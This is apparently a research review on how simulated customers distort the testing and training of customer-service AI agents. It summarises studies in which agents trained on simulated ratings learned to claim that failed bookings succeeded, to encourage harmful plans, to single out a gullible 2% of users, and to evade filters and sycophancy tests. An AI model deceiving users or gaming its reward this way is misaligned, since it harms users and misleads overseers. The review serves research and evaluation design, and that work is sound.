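Participants judged 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of the runs that it scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. At face value, people reported success slightly more often when τ-bench recorded a failure than when it recorded a success.

The survey's answer options may explain part of this disagreement. One option was "No due to a policy issue, which the agent clearly explained", and the agent earned full reward in 81% of the runs where participants chose it. If the 33% includes those answers, some of the apparent disagreements are correct refusals, where the participant's answer is consistent with the checker's score.

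The 70.6% is harder to interpret. A participant playing Mei Davis, the τ-bench customer with the water bottle, knows whether the agent was clear, whether it told her both savings and whether it claimed to have returned the bottle. She doesn't know what it wrote to the database, and she isn't waiting for a real refund. If the agent claims a return that it didn't make, a real customer would find out a week later, but the participant has little reason to report a failure unless she notices something in the tool activity.

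The checker also makes mistakes. It rejects valid solutions that its annotator didn't foresee, and later audits found faulty tasks in this version of τ-bench. People who play a customer make different kinds of errors. They can say whether an explanation was easy to follow or whether they would use the agent again, but they can't confirm that what it told them was true, so a test of deception shouldn't use their satisfaction as evidence of honesty.

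Simulated customers are a poor substitute for real ones even in rating satisfaction. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human higher than people did, by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. It rated task success slightly lower than they did.

### Asking the model to be less agreeable

An obvious remedy is to describe how real customers behave in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

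| Share of the customer's turns | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Change of approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The model's politeness moved towards the human rate, but its uncertainty overshot the human rate, and it expressed less frustration after the researchers asked for more. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error grew from .18 to .29. This was one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might well succeed. A developer who writes "be sceptical" into a role specification still has to measure what the instruction does, because it may change something else or have the opposite effect.

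### Whom the simulated customer resembles

People also differ from each other. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To select the tasks, they had GPT-4o play the customer five times in each one, then chose three tasks for each possible number of agent successes, from zero to five. In each of nine groups, about 40 people (22 in one group) attempted four of these 18 tasks.

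Before involving any people, they changed only the model playing the customer across all 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This 9-point difference is smaller than the 15 points in UserProxyBench, but it could still change the order of a leaderboard. The newer model may have seen the benchmark in training, which could explain some of the difference.

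With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the simulated customer on the same tasks. The averages are close, but the simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and some moderate ones too easy. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

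The way the researchers chose the tasks exaggerates part of this. A task with a true success rate of one in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), which puts it in the "never" group. Another five runs with the same simulated customer would probably have produced some successes in that group. This explains less of the gap at 60%, which isn't an extreme, though with only three tasks per level, one unusual task can change the result considerably. Rerunning the chosen tasks with the simulated customer and comparing people with those new results would remove the problem.

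The fit also varied between groups of people. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Calibration error, in points | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

A group of 40 people yields about 160 conversations over six levels, so chance alone would produce a calibration error of roughly 5 to 7 points. Small differences in that error therefore mean little. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the evidence for a difference between the two American dialects is stronger. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained after the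 researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55, the gap was 19 points. However, all the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

The first group shows that matching an average is not enough. Speakers of Standard American English had a success rate of 50.6%, almost exactly the same as the simulated customer's, but the calibration error for them was 11.7 points because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average.

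Seshadri and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. Telling the simulated customer to limit polite phrases reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India, barely changed it for Nigeria and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. After the politeness instruction, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. If every task's true success rate equalled its measured one, seven or eight would change level by chance on a second set of five runs. More would change if some tasks had reached the top or bottom level by luck, so it is hard to say how many of the changes the instruction caused.

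### Where the two studies agree

| | 451-person study | Four-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 165, retail and airline | 18, retail |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% in the US |
| Success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Polite turns, GPT-4o and people | 49.0% and 15.3% | 39.2% and 19.9% |
| Length of messages | GPT-4o wrote far fewer very short ones | Similar on average |

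Both studies found that simulated customers were much politer than people and that an agent's score depended on who played the customer. They differ on how much simulation raises the agent's score. The larger study found that agents succeeded more often when most general-purpose models played the customer than when people did, while the four-country study found a small difference overall, with errors in both directions. The studies used different tasks, agents and participants, and only the larger one reports screening its human conversations, so I wouldn't treat either gap as a constant to subtract from a benchmark score.

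In the four-country study, simulated customers asked a question in 18.8% of their turns, and people in 9.8%. If that held for questions about fees, a phone-company agent that lies only when asked would get more chances to lie in simulation than in real calls, and the attempt rate per call measured in simulation would be too high. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Real customers misread things, and some will keep an unwanted contract even after an honest call. A control run with an honest agent and simulated customers may understate how often that happens.

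### Models trained to write like users

Most simulated customers are models trained to be helpful assistants and then prompted to act as the person being helped. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that this causes the trouble, and that better assistants can be worse at simulating users. They used 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT to train models to write the person's side. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the person wanted. The models learned to produce each of the person's messages from that summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when the person would stop.

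The larger of the two resulting models, UserLM-8B, did well on the paper's own tests. Software for detecting machine-written text gave its opening messages an average 80% likelihood of being human-written, compared with 90% for real ones and 3% for GPT-4o's. When an assistant failed to answer and suggested a different topic, UserLM-8B kept to its original request 94.65% of the time, compared with 70.95% for GPT-4o. This second result is relevant to manipulation, because an agent that distracts a customer from cancelling also relies on the customer dropping the original request. The test had no human participants, so real people's rate could be higher or lower than either figure.

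Naous and colleagues also had UserLM-8B ask GPT-4o for help with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 57.4, compared with 74.6 when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. They regard the lower score as more realistic, and it may be, but this comparison had no human participants either. UserLM-8B also added demands that were not in the task, including restrictions on how to write the program, far more often than the GPT-4o user did (43.8% against 1.1%), so part of the difference may be due to harder tasks.

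Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, object to training a model to imitate people's wording. Their model generates a description of the person's state of mind, such as a stance or an emotion, and then writes a response. During reinforcement learning, a judge rewards descriptions that are consistent with what the real person wrote. They claim that this method captures the main points of people's responses better than imitation does.

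Neither approach did well in customer service. UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and HumanLM-opinion scored 46.9, the lowest of all 31 models. The agent also succeeded less often with these two models and the study's two other specialised models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions rather than to greater realism. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

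Their explanation seems right, though small size can't be the only reason. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of similar size, scored 69.5, higher than all four specialised models. A τ-bench customer has to keep track of order numbers and second choices, whereas UserLM-8B learned from brief summaries that deliberately left out such details. But its reactions to errors scored 80.0, above GPT-4o's 72.4, so the training may have taught it something useful. It would be fairer to train a model on real customer-service conversations and test it on different customers, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

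### Which arguments change a mind

None of these studies measured whether a customer believes what he hears. The closest evidence comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) paired each of 3,016 marked replies with an unmarked reply to the same post. Eight models played the post's author and judged whether each reply changed their view.

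Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from .079 for GPT-4o-mini to .178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, these values mean the models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people.

Their overall error rates were similar, but the direction of error varied widely. The percentages below follow from the paper's error rates.

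| Model and instruction | Accepted replies that had persuaded the author | Accepted replies that had not | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, as the author | 84% | 75% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, as the author | 57% | 44% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7, as the author | 38% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, as an observer | 24% | 17% | 20% |

If a developer switched from GLM-4.7 to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the same arguments would persuade the simulated person more than twice as often. MiniMax-M2.5 was persuaded at exactly the same rate as the people in the sample, but it was right only about 56% of the time, so the wrong replies often persuaded it. Tuning a simulated customer to change his mind as often as people do would not fix that problem.

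The last row shows the effect of wording the task differently. The Gemini model accepted 80% of replies when it played the author, but only 20% when it was asked to predict whether the author would change their mind. All eight models were more resistant when predicting. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model facing an argument directly tends to accommodate it, as assistants tend to agree with their users. For the phone company, the prompts "you are the customer" and "predict what this customer would do" could therefore produce very different yield rates from the same model.

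The models also responded to different features of an argument than people did. When a reply introduced words that the original post hadn't used, people were more likely to change their minds and models were less likely to. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 41.7% of post authors but an average of 24.3% of models, though only about 1% of replies did this. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility were much more common, and persuaded 57.1% of authors and 65.9% of models. A test with a simulated customer might therefore understate the danger of appeals to guilt and overstate the danger of claims of expertise.

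Some of the poor agreement has causes other than the models themselves. They were given no information about the author beyond the post, and the study doesn't report how well other people could have predicted the outcome. An unmarked reply may also have contributed to a change of mind later in the discussion. The people who wrote the posts had all volunteered to hear objections, and the 50% figure results from the pairing, so it doesn't measure how often people yield.

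### People steered by a hidden incentive

*The Hidden Puppet Master* measured how much people's beliefs changed in conversation with GPT-4o. Its 1,035 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with the model for five to ten exchanges. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial to the user, and instructions to use manipulative tactics, while in the other two it had neither. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even at high risk.

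The average change was 15.8 points. This figure is not a measure of the effect of manipulation, because it counts moves towards and away from the model's goal equally and includes the two control conditions. The median change was near zero. The harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds of a participant moving towards the harmful belief, which is better evidence of manipulation. A smaller run with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people gave almost the same average change.

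Four models then tried to predict each participant's final rating from the first rating and the transcript.

| Model | Correlation with the real change | Average error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .460 | 14.33 | −1.27 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | .436 | 16.55 | +2.80 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | .409 | 15.87 | +2.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | .384 | 15.64 | −0.13 |

The correlations show that transcripts contain some information about whose beliefs will change. But a program that always predicted no change would have an average error equal to the average change, about 15.8 points. GPT-4o's average error was a point and a half lower than that, and Llama-3.1-70B's was higher. GPT-4o tended to predict too little change, while Llama and Gemini tended to predict too much. Adding each participant's age, personality and values made no consistent difference. These models made predictions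 without taking part in the conversation, so the result is better evidence about using a separate model to read beliefs from a transcript than about using a model to play the customer.

Scores for manipulative language were no better at predicting the change. The study applied four earlier detection methods to the conversations, and only one of their nine measures, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a statistically significant correlation with the size of the change, at .137. This fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that more manipulative tactics don't reliably change more minds. The scores from the study's own judge had a correlation of .57 with human ratings, but on fewer than 20 conversations, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .8.

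GPT-4o is an old model, and newer systems may move people further. Participants also gave their second rating right after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether any change lasted.

### Yield rates still missing

No study described here told real and simulated customers the same lie and compared how often each group acted on it. In the phone company case, such a study would tell both groups that a free cancellation costs $200, keep all other conditions identical, and count how many in each group stay. Until someone does this for a given model and role specification, the yield rate measured with them describes only that simulated customer.

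Evidence is weakest for the people whom manipulation could hurt most. *The Hidden Puppet Master* avoided severe harms, for good ethical reasons, and says that it may understate manipulation where more is at stake. The customer-service studies included older participants, but they measured whether the agent completed a return, not whether it could frighten a customer out of making one. None of these studies measured how often people who are confused, in debt or dependent on the service give in to manipulation, and a line in a role specification such as "in debt and sad today" can't supply that rate.

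These studies also lack counterparties with something to lose. People played customers, sought advice or defended an opinion, and a wrong decision usually had no consequences for them. The simulated supplier in *Vending-Bench* that cut its price by 40% after hearing a claim of exclusivity had no margin to protect and no manager to answer to. A real wholesaler might check the order history first, or might give the discount to keep the account.

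## Training an agent against simulated users

A simulated customer that gives in too easily during a test makes the agent's score wrong. Training against the same customer also changes the agent, because reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. A fault that barely affects a test can therefore end up shaping most of the agent's conversations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the phone company's agent happens to tell customers "your account manager has already approved this" in 1% of its calls. The phrase always wins the simulated customer over, while other approaches work half the time. In a test, the phrase raises the agent's success rate from 50% to 50.5%. Suppose the developer then trains the agent in rounds, keeping only the successful calls and teaching the agent to reproduce them in the same proportions. The odds that a call includes the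 phrase start at 1 to 99 and double every round, so the agent uses it in about 56% of calls after seven rounds and 91% after ten, without needing to understand why it works.

### Four settings and a rating from 1 to 10

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this happening with language models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, to please simulated users in four settings.

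| Setting | What the user brings | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | To hide that the booking tool had failed |
| Action-advice | Doubts about trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that the user tries it |
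| Political-questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations, about 130,000 in all. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then took the user's perspective and rated each of the agent's replies from 1 to 10. In action-advice, GPT-4o-mini did the rating, because Llama's ratings weren't realistic enough. The program didn't use the single number that the model would have written. It read the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to each rating $k$ and computed the average,

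$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p_k.$$

Williams and colleagues wanted to imitate the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products, which most users press only occasionally. Models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback that rarely, so the program derived it from the ratings. In each round, the top-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. A round usually sampled 160 conversations from each environment, so ten fell into each group. Because the rule only ranked conversations, ten counted as good in every round, even if their ratings were only a fraction of a point higher than the rest.

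Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. The updated agent held the next round of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in action-advice. Harmful behaviour also appeared with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

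Only two of the published measures, the reward and whether the user took the harmful action in action-advice, come directly from the environment. A program can read both exactly, but a language model produced them. The reward is a model's rating, and the action is a random draw whose probability depends on a model's estimate of how likely the user was to go ahead. A GPT-4o-mini judge scored everything else, including whether the agent lied, mentioned an error or encouraged harm.

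### A booking that never went through

In one of the booking conversations, a simulated customer wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* as an anniversary present for their parents. The agent asks for the date and theatre, the customer gives them, and the agent calls its tool. The tool returns a database error and an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. The customer, who sees none of this, then rates the agent's next message.

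Agents that admitted the error tended to get low ratings. Over the rounds, the agent mentioned errors less and learned other responses. It sometimes claimed that the booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the plan with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" It also learned to keep asking for details as if it had never called the tool.

Lying gets the agent a better rating because the customer gives the rating before reaching the theatre. The customer doesn't have to be especially trusting, since nobody can object to an error they can't see. This makes the booking result easier to apply to real products than the therapy result. A company creates the same incentive if it asks for a rating straight after the conversation, and it can remove much of that incentive by waiting until after the show.

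The booking tool always failed, so any claim of success was false, and a judge only had to recognise the claim. The question about the weather is much harder to recognise as an attempt to avoid bad news, because it could be sensible advice and contains no claim to check against a record.

### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning the agent could get a good rating from them by harmful means. Williams and colleagues considered this least realistic for therapy-talk, where many people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement, so they reran that setting with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The two groups also had different instructions for rating replies.

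Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would be hard to detect from the average rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary users rate good advice 8 and encouragement 2, while gameable users rate them 4 and 9. Giving everyone good advice would average 7.92, encouraging everyone would average 2.14, and encouraging only the gameable users would average 8.02. Targeting the 2% is therefore the agent's best policy, but its average is only 0.10 higher than that of giving everyone good advice.

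The agent could identify gameable users even when they weren't described as "gullible". In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced that description with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the agent learned the harmful behaviour faster. When both groups opened with identical messages, the agent had to infer the user's type from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

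Public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) didn't detect the targeting. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained agent scored no differently from the original model, so a developer who relied on those tests would have released it.

### Filtering out the bad conversations

An obvious precaution is to have a judge remove harmful conversations before the agent learns from them. Williams and colleagues tested four versions of this, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the first three, the judge received either a general question about harm, a list of principles, or a five-point scale on which any score above 2 led to removal. In the fourth, the program kept the rejected conversations and used them as bad examples.

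Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the agent still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that passed the filter. In booking-assistance, filtering could stop the agent from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the agent then steered customers away from booking, which the judge was less likely to reject.

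Once the judge had removed the conversations containing lies, the highest-rated ones left were those in which the agent avoided the error in some other way. Training against a filter favours whatever behaviour the filter misses. GPT-4o-mini was the filter's judge and also did most of the scoring afterwards, so it might have missed the same behaviour again, and the measured benefit of filtering could be too large.

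Mixing ordinary safety data into the training worked no better. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, but it improved the agent's results on the public tests, which made the agent look safer than it was.

### What a susceptible minority can show

The obvious objection is that Williams and colleagues built the gullibility into their simulated users and environments. They told some users to reward encouragement, arranged for harmful actions to turn out well in the action-advice environment, and made the booking tool fail. The agent then found what they had put there, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender found the polarisation in its programmed users.

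Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. But they argue that the simulated users don't have to be typical, because an agent can learn in training to find and exploit even a small minority of people who rate harmful replies highly. Such people very likely exist.

That reply supports the claim that training can teach an agent to target users who reward harmful replies, if the agent can recognise those users and learns from their ratings. The experiment doesn't measure how common this would be in real use, and Williams and colleagues don't claim that it does. The 2% is a setting of the experiment, not an estimate of how many people are susceptible. Real susceptible users would probably also be less consistent than simulated ones. Someone might thank a chatbot on Friday for encouraging a bet and resent it on Monday, and such mixed ratings would make it harder for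 the agent to learn to target them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues found a related effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), so the problem isn't limited to simulated raters. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. As Williams and colleagues describe the study, this training taught models to convince people that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right.

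Williams and colleagues consider the human result a conservative estimate of what would happen with users' own ratings, because a model usually knows nothing about a paid evaluator and can't tailor its deception to that person. But evaluators may be easier to fool in other ways. They can miss a bug in an unfamiliar program, for example, while a customer who is falsely told that tickets were booked will eventually find out.

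### When the reward comes from the records

Developers of tool-using agents can avoid ratings by rewarding the agent when the database ends up in the correct state. *MUA-RL* (2025) claims to be the first method to put simulated users inside reinforcement learning for such agents, and it pairs them with a working database that validates the results of tool calls. Other projects use subjective scores. Tang and colleagues use one small model both to play the customer and to award −1, 0 or 1 at the end, so a weakness in that model can affect both the conversation and its score. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant to maximise its average rating across the turns of a conversation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes UserRL, a framework whose standard training environments include persuasion, where the agent practises changing a simulated person's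 mind.

An agent rewarded on the basis of records can't earn credit for a booking that doesn't exist, but it can still learn habits that work on only one simulated customer. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, call this "user-simulator hacking". They trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on business tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and a reward for moving the database towards its correct final state. The only difference in training was the customer's sampling temperature, 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other.

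The agent trained with the more predictable customer, at 0.1, earned a higher reward sooner. Its success on τ²-bench also stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's success on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent earned less reward in training, but its success with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually exceeded the first agent's.

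Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. If so, an agent could earn reward without doing the work by getting the simulated user to disclose information too early. But they infer this from the training curves and show no transcripts of it. The agent might only have grown used to one simulated customer's way of writing and begun to misread others, which would be a failure to transfer rather than exploitation.

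Their main result has the same weakness as the first agent's training curve. Training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer both in training and in that test. For several of the other models in the comparison, GPT-4.1 played the customer instead. Some of the gain could therefore be specific to DeepSeek-V3.2, though the main training used the more varied customer.

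Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, found a clearer example of a bad habit that the records can't show. They trained a small Qwen model on τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the reward depends only on the final state of the database. In some tests, a program replaced parts of the customer's replies with a marker for inaudible speech. When the missing part was the customer's "yes", the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead without an answer 18% of the time. After training with a customer whose replies always came through in full, it went ahead without an answer 78% of the time.

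The Mei Davis task has the same gap, since its score doesn't depend on her consent. A cooperative simulated customer probably says yes so reliably that waiting for the answer rarely affects the reward. An agent trained this way could return goods that a real customer had decided to keep.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether an agent trained with one simulated customer does as well with another. They trained one agent with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and another with gpt-oss-120b. Halfway through training, each agent did better with its own customer, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but this pattern had disappeared by the end. All these differences were within the noise, and the two customers came from the same model family, so this is weak evidence either way.

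### From a simulated user to real ones

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a three-billion-parameter assistant on open conversation, without tools, and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a model prompted to play a human user. Another was the same model after further training on what people had written to ChatGPT, the approach that produced UserLM-8B. Two other models judged each conversation and supplied the reward. After training, 283 people compared the assistants, and automated judges compared them on WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations.

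| Comparison | Wins with people | Wins on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% ± 4.2 | 55.4% ± 2.7 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% ± 3.8 | 68.4% ± 2.6 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the role-playing user | 57.3% ± 3.8 | 63.9% ± 2.7 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulated user earned more reward during training, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. Adding personas made the role-playing user more useful for training, as measured by WildBench, but still less useful than the fine-tuned one. Using a larger model for the role-playing user brought no clear gain.

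Suh and colleagues attribute this failure to unrealistic conversations, which prepared the assistant for the wrong kind of user. Gullible raters can't explain it, because the simulated user didn't rate anything. They also found that assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the fine-tuned user, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user coped with both kinds. At least in this experiment, then, poor performance with a second simulator predicted the failure with people.

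Direct evidence about manipulation is scarce. The clearest case of a tool-using agent exploiting a simulated customer is still Williams and colleagues' booking agent, which learned to lie in a setting where admitting an error earned low ratings. Among the studies that took the reward from the records, only Zeng and colleagues explicitly report such exploitation, and their curves could have another explanation. Suh and colleagues measured which assistant people preferred, which is weak evidence of whether it was honest with them. None of these studies trained a tool-using agent on simulated customers and then counted how often it lied to real ones.

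### Checks during training

A developer can look for these faults in three ways, and each misses something.

| What the agent has learned | A different simulated user | Records compared with the reward | Reading the best-rewarded transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| To claim a booking that failed | May miss it, since that user can't see the log either | Finds it | Finds it, if the reader has the tool log |
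| To steer customers away from booking | May miss it | Shows few bookings but not why | Finds it, though readers may disagree |
| To act without a "yes" | Misses it if that user always agrees | Misses it if only the final database counts | Finds it |
| To rely on one simulator's habits | Finds it | Misses it, because the task really succeeds | Hard to spot |

The developer should also test the agent with a held-out simulated user, one that comes from another model family and never appears in training. These tests should take place before training starts and at intervals from then on, because Zeng and colleagues' agent looked fine until more than halfway through. The gain matters more than the final score, since some simulated customers are harder to serve. In an invented example, training raises success from 50% to 80% with the usual customer and from 45% to 55% with the held-out one, gains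 of 30 and 10 points. With 200 independent runs behind each percentage, the 20-point difference between the gains has a 95% interval of about 7 to 33 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Similar gains would be reassuring but not conclusive, because language models share habits, as they did in Chen and colleagues' study of online arguments. A developer who uses the held-out customer to decide when to stop training needs another for the final test, because choosing the stopping point this way will inflate the agent's score with the first.

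**A developer can watch for reward that rises while success in the records does not.** In the booking experiment, a count of completed bookings would have stayed at zero while the ratings climbed. When the reward comes from the database, the developer needs another record that doesn't affect the reward. Bao and colleagues' method provides one by having a program delete the customer's "yes" from a sample of conversations and check whether the agent changes the database anyway.

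**The developer should read the transcripts with the highest reward**, because these are the conversations the agent is learning to repeat. The developer also needs the tool log, because without it a false claim that the tickets are booked looks like excellent service. A random sample is useful too, but it can easily miss a small group of victims. If the agent misleads 2% of users, 50 random transcripts have a 36% chance of including none of them. The developer should therefore also sort the transcripts by anything the agent could use to tell users apart, even details as trivial as a favourite colour, and read some from each group.

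## Estimating how simulator faults shift a safety result

No set of checks removes every fault from a simulated customer, so a developer has to estimate how far the remaining faults could have shifted a result, and in which direction. The direction matters because a false alarm may delay the release of a safe agent, while false reassurance puts a dangerous one in front of customers.

### Which way each fault pushes

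The same fault can push two scores in opposite directions. In the table, the middle column covers scores based on what the agent says, such as the attempt rate. The last column covers scores based on what the simulated person then does or believes.

| Fault in the simulated person | Effect on a score of the agent's conduct | Effect on a score of the person's response |
|---|---|---|
| Too gullible | False reassurance, if he gives in before the agent needs to lie | False alarm |
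| Too suspicious | False alarm, if his resistance provokes lies that most customers would never hear | False reassurance |
| Too cooperative | False reassurance, because he gives the agent little to overcome | False alarm without an honest control, false reassurance with one |
| Too forthcoming | False reassurance in a test of whether the agent pries | False alarm, if the details help the agent tailor its pressure |
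| Refuses to play someone vulnerable or hostile | False reassurance | False reassurance |
| Leaves the role | Either | Either |
| Recognisable as a machine | Either, depending on what the agent concludes from it | Either, for the same reason |

A simulated customer who is so cooperative that he agrees to almost anything will keep his phone contract whether the call is honest or manipulative. This shrinks the difference between the tested agent and the control, so real manipulation can go undetected.

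Refusal is the only fault that shifts the result in the same direction in both columns. *SimAI* (2026) used simulated vulnerable users to look for safety failures, and in one case the agent called a deluded user's reasoning "breathtaking". If the simulator had refused to play that user, the test would have missed this failure. Similarly, if a simulated supplier is supposed to cheat but deals fairly, the test can't show how the agent treats someone who cheats it.

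A simulated user that leaves its role often goes back to acting like an assistant. Naous and colleagues tested for this by having the assistant admit that it didn't know the answer to the user's question and ask the user for help. If the simulated user then supplies the answer, it has left its role. In a manipulation test, a simulated customer that starts acting like an assistant might help the agent finish the sale or warn the agent that its claim is false.

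Developers can also introduce a bias on purpose. *CuBEs* (2026) compared seven models as simulated users by how strongly each brought out misbehaviour in three other models over three turns, then chose Gemini 3 Flash because it scored close to the best and cost the least. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting rate measures how often an agent misbehaves when deliberately provoked.

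### Attempts, yields and the background

Let $a$ be the attempt rate, $y$ the yield rate and $b$ the background rate, which is how often the same outcome occurs in calls without manipulation. The harm rate is then

$$h = a\,y + (1-a)\,b.$$

Suppose the phone company's agent lies about the fee in 30% of calls, customers keep their contracts after 55% of those lies, and 5% of customers keep them after a call without a lie. (All the phone-company numbers in this section are invented.) The harm rate is

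$$.30 \times .55 + .70 \times .05 = .165 + .035 = .20.$$

Subtracting the background gives

$$h - b = a\,(y-b) = .30 \times .50 = .15,$$

which is the 15-point difference from the honest control agent in the earlier example of 200 calls.

Under the formula, different faults can produce the same harm rate, so the rate alone isn't enough to identify the fault. If real customers yielded to 30% of the lies instead of 55%, the harm rate would be 12.5%. It would also be 12.5% if they yielded to 55% but heard lies in only 15% of calls. Correcting the yield rate requires evidence about how people respond to lies, while correcting the attempt rate requires conversations that give the agent realistic occasions to lie.

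The second equation also assumes that customers who heard a lie would otherwise have stayed at the ordinary background rate. This assumption is wrong if the agent lies mainly to people who insist on leaving, because hardly any of them would have stayed after an honest answer. Copies of those calls in which the agent gives the true figure provide a background rate for those customers.

### A ranking that reverses

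A simulated customer with the wrong yield rate can still show which of two agents is safer, provided that the error affects both agents alike. Suppose agent A often lies crudely, claiming that cancelling costs $4,000. Agent B lies half as often but more plausibly, quoting a $200 fee that applies only to other people's contracts. If simulated customers believe both lies equally often, but real people believe only B's, the test will make B look safer even though B deceives more people.

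| | Attempt rate | Yield, simulated | Harm, simulated | Yield, people | Harm, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | .30 | .55 | 16.5% | .10 | 3% |
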